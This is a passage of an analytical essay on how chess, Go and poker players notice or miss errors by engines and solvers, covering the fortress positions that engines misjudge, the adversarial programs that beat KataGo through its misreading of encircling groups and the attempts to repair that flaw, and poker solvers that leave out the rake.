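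Carlsen's case fits this interpretation. He admired AlphaZero and adopted some of its ideas, and later helped to found a professional Freestyle tour. He therefore has a commercial interest in the format, as well as a competitive one, because the strongest player in the world stands to gain when opponents can't rely on preparation. Other grandmasters may enter mainly for the prize money, so taking part doesn't prove that they endorse the format, just as playing the engine's openings doesn't prove that they endorse those.

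Go has no shuffled version as chess does, but its professionals also try to avoid each other's preparation. Shin uses AI to study his opponents' habits and, knowing that they study his, to prepare so that they can't predict him. Like the chess players who unanimously valued surprise, he dislikes being predictable, and he describes world championship finals as fierce contests to keep one's moves from being read.

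Freestyle games could also help distinguish understanding from memory. Researchers could take grandmasters who often push a rook's pawn far up the board in standard chess, count how often they do so from shuffled starts, and check whether the push suits the new positions. The twenty unfamiliar corners would test a Go player in a similar way.

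## Machine errors that players noticed or missed

If professionals approve of machine moves because the moves are good, they should also reject some that are bad. Shin Jin-seo says that an engine's top choice is not automatically right, but a player can believe that without ever having caught an engine in a mistake. Engines and solvers do make mistakes, and records show who noticed in a few cases.

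### A sacrifice that engines overlooked

In 2020 the Korean professional Park Junghwan played Kang Dongyun in a national squad league. During a fight, Park made a sacrifice based on connect-and-die, a trap in which a player who connects threatened stones loses the whole group. According to Fairbairn's *AI misses move of the year*, the squad's coaches chose the sacrifice as the best move of 2020, partly because AI had overlooked it.

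The coaches didn't name the program, so forum users tested the position themselves. One small KataGo network hadn't found Park's move after 200,000 simulated continuations. Another user ran KataGo on his phone, and it gave Park's move a win rate of 16.9%, against 73.9% for its own choice. When that user played Park's move, the engine immediately rated White as winning.

David Wu, who created KataGo, confirmed that older networks had trouble finding the move and said that newer ones should find it. He also used KataGo to show that the sacrifice was best only because Kang had just made a mistake. If Kang had defended better, White should have made his group safe instead.

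Park could judge the move without an engine because he could read the sequence to its end and see whether the stones died. A player can also use an engine to correct its own error by putting the move on the board, as the phone user did. But the player has to think of the move first, and someone who looks only at the moves the engine marks would never have tried this one.

### Fortresses in chess

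In a chess fortress, the defender has far less material but the attacker's pieces can't get in. A person can check that the defender guards every entry square and has a safe move to repeat, and conclude that the extra material will never matter. An engine that searches twenty moves ahead finds the attacker still a queen up at the end of every line, but those lines don't show that the next twenty moves will be the same.

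In 2017 the Penrose Institute publicised a position in which Black has a huge material advantage but his pieces are hemmed in. ChessBase's *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)* reports that engines put Black 25 to 30 pawns ahead, although people can see that White draws easily. Lichess's formula converts a 25-pawn advantage into a 99.99% chance of winning. Yet an engine playing White defends perfectly. Business Standard adds that engines also often misjudge fortresses in practical play but still find the best moves. A player who copied the engine's moves as White in the Penrose position would draw, but one who believed its score might resign.

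Misjudging a fortress can matter more when a player has to decide whether to allow one. The Spectator describes a game from April 2025 in which Leela Chess Zero gave up its queen on move 47, leaving Stockfish's queen and rooks with no way in. Stockfish played on for another 85 moves and even sacrificed a rook to try to break through, but the game was drawn. The columnist says people can readily see what Stockfish could not. He knew the result when he wrote that, but the idea was already familiar to chess players. He cites a classic game in which Hazai gave up his queen for a knight to build a fortress. Leela Chess Zero had also foreseen the fortress against Stockfish, so a player who compared the two engines would have had reason to doubt Stockfish's score.

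Programmers have been reducing this weakness. The developers of Stockfish 18 (2026) say it evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) trained a team of AlphaZero players to play differently from one another. The team solved more of the puzzles that engines handle badly, including Penrose's, than AlphaZero did alone. According to the paper, such positions are becoming rarer, but modern engines still handle some badly even though people can solve most of them.

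Opening evaluations are a harder test because nobody can verify them by checking a few squares. The ideal case would be a chess opening that engines rated as bad, that grandmasters kept playing for good reasons, and that a newer engine then rated as sound, but no such case seems to be well documented. The nearest example comes from Go on a small 9 × 9 board, for which KataGo's analysis is available as a set of opening books. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that the great majority of lines rated as draws in 2024 are still rated that way, but that the evaluations of some other variations have changed greatly. A player who memorised one of those variations in 2024 may have learned a mistake, and would probably have had no reason of her own to suspect it.

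### The flaw that daily study did not expose

Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for ways of beating KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). It found that KataGo misjudges certain large encircling groups, rating them as safe when the opponent can capture them. The program won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions a move, which is much stronger than any person, and 72% of a smaller set of games when KataGo searched ten million. The program was otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat it. Its wins contradict Lee Sedol's claim, made after his retirement, that AI is an "entity that cannot be defeated" (quoted in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, 2023).

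Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method from the program's games and then used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, according to a report quoted in PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board*. He also beat a top KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would make a professional virtually certain to beat any opponent.

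Professionals had been studying with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before. Yet people can understand the engine's mistake. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, say that even a novice can easily learn to defend against the attack. A professional who came across such a group would therefore have had an independent reason to distrust the engine's evaluation, but she would hardly ever have come across one.

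In the discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu estimates that large groups of this kind whose safety is in real doubt occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. A professional who plays sixty games a year would meet one at most about once every 17 years, and this rarity kept players from seeing KataGo misjudge them. Wu thinks the rarity also explains why KataGo makes these errors. It learned by playing itself, and a simplified way of judging a group's safety worked in more than 99.9% of its games, so it had little pressure to learn a better one.

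Professionals had little competitive reason to look for the flaw. A surprising opening can win a game between people, but a threat to an encircling group works only if the opponent doesn't see it, and human professionals can see it.

In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, however, Wu dates the discovery of this misjudgement to about 2020 or 2021 and says that he found it in other engines when he tested them. In another thread, luigi's *Ars Technica article about go*, he says that the new program was the first to play for such positions automatically. Go programmers therefore already knew that engines misread these groups, but not that an opponent could reliably reach them from an empty board. Finding that out took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

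KataGo's display would have given users little warning. In the games it lost, its estimated chance of winning was typically above 99% until late in the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture. With Park's sacrifice, a user could correct the engine by playing a single move, but here a user who followed its recommended line for a few moves would usually have seen the same high estimate.

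### Attempts at repair

In December 2022 Wu's team began using positions with these groups to start a small fraction of KataGo's practice games. Within months the engine could beat the original program, but researchers then trained new opponents against the repaired versions. Tseng and colleagues also tested two other remedies. They ran nine rounds of training an opponent and then repairing KataGo. They also built an engine around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, to find out whether the usual kind was to blame.

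| Engine | Repair | Positions searched per move | Win rate of opponent trained against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | practice positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | more practice positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| Researchers' version of KataGo | nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
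| Researchers' new engine | different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the opponents had different amounts of training and engines are harder to beat when they search more. *Beyond the Board* reports that the same opponent's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. The repairs made the engines harder to beat and increased the computation needed to beat them, but none removed the flaw.

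The new opponents mostly won with variations on the same kind of group. People see little difference between these variations and find them about equally easy to handle, but the repaired engines did not reliably apply what they had learned from one variation to another. In the twenty-corner test of understanding, a player with this weakness would do well on the corners she had studied but fail when a stone was moved.

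Engines have also made errors in positions that occur in ordinary play, and these have proved easier to fix. Earlier Go engines often misplayed ladders and the Flying Knife joseki, and programmers have since added specific countermeasures for both. KataGo, for example, trained on hand-made Flying Knife positions. *Adversarial policies in Go* records that the professional Ryan Li chose this joseki against the researchers' new engine, which had not trained on such positions, and the weakness seems to have reappeared. Players who learned the joseki from early engines may have memorised some mistakes.

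KataGo's developers still rely on people to find its errors. Nate Morse told Lantz in 2026 that members of an online computer-Go community welcome positions that KataGo misreads, so that it can train on them. Most involve complicated questions of whether a group of stones lives or dies. It is unclear whether encircling groups are still a serious weakness. The latest version that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test of a later one.

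### What a poker solver was not told

A solver's mistakes usually begin with what its user enters or leaves out. In the earlier example with a $100 pot, a solver given $100 as the only bet size will recommend that bet, but will switch to $200 if the user adds that size. *Poker solver*, from the training site PokerSkill, says of such changes that "the question changed". That is fair, but a user who didn't know she had asked the wrong question still gets bad advice.

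Players can also forget the rake, the fee that the house takes from the pot. Suppose it takes 5% of any pot that reaches a showdown. A player who calls a $100 bet into a $100 pot competes for $300, of which the house keeps $15. She now needs to win 100/285, or 35.1% of the time, instead of 33.3%. If her opponent bluffs with a third of his bets, as the solution without a fee recommends, each call loses an average of

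$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 100 - \tfrac{1}{3} \times 185 = \$5$$

A solver that includes the fee has him bluff slightly more, with 35.1% of his bets, because she needs better odds to call.

She probably wouldn't discover this from her results. Each call either wins $185 or loses $100, so she would need roughly 2,900 such calls to distinguish an average loss of $5 from breaking even. But the house publishes its fee, so she can find the omission by comparing the solver's settings with the rules of her game, without being a stronger player than the solver.

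Professional gambler Steve Zolotow warns Card Player's readers that not every published solution includes an ante or the rake. The size of each player's stack, the money they have left, also matters. According to Card Player's *Myths and Misconceptions About Game Theory and Poker Solvers Part Two*, a solver with 18 big blinds might mix folds, calls, small raises and all-in bets before the flop, but with around eight it will usually only fold or go all in. QuintAce changed the rake, antes and stack sizes in its model, and each change measurably affected the strategy. These warnings come from writers and vendors, though, and first-hand accounts of players discovering such an omission are hard to find.

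There is one hint that successful poker players allow for differences between a solver's assumptions and real games. *Preflop Basics*, an anonymous set of notes on online games, reports that good players call raises less often than a standard solution recommends. It attributes this to shorter stacks and higher fees than the solution assumes, and concludes that the players are close to optimal. That may be right, but cautious players would also call less often, even if they had never thought about the fees.

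Poker players also have opponents who profit from finding their errors. In *Exploiting GTO Bet Sizing*, the professional Galfond writes that players who try to imitate solvers often choose the wrong bet sizes, and that a nearly correct strategy is vulnerable to an opponent who knows which way it errs. Poker professionals therefore have a reason to look for mistakes in solver-based play, whereas Go professionals never had a similar reason to look for mistakes involving encircling groups.

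### Whether rare errors spoil ordinary advice

One reply to the Go research is that it hardly bears on what professionals learn from engines. A player who asks KataGo about an early 3-3 invasion will almost never reach a position with a doubtful encircling group, so KataGo's failure to judge such groups correctly should barely affect the answer. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* argues similarly about chess. It shows an obviously drawn position that Stockfish rates as winning, but points out that another engine, Komodo, beat the top grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura after starting two pawns down.

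The reply is convincing for normal games. Professionals who trusted KataGo between 2019 and 2022 probably lost very little by not knowing about the flaw, and their failure to find it doesn't show that they would have accepted a visibly wrong answer. But years of successful use reveal little about how an engine performs in positions its users never reach. Wang and colleagues conclude that finding such weaknesses may require programs trained to attack other programs.

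The reply doesn't cover small errors in common positions. If an engine rates one opening move a point too high, professionals will meet the position every week but have no capture to read out and no published rule to check. They may all adopt the move, and only a stronger engine is likely to correct them. Park's sacrifice and the chess fortresses show that players can recognise a machine's error when they can work out the truth for themselves, but they can't do that with most of the opening advice they have taken from engines.

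Researchers could test whether professionals notice an engine's errors by asking them to review games in which some of the displayed evaluations were deliberately wrong. The errors could include a few misjudged capturing sequences that a player can read out and a few opening moves overrated by two or three points. If professionals objected to the errors in the captures but accepted those in the openings, their approval would depend on the quality of the evaluations only where they could check it.
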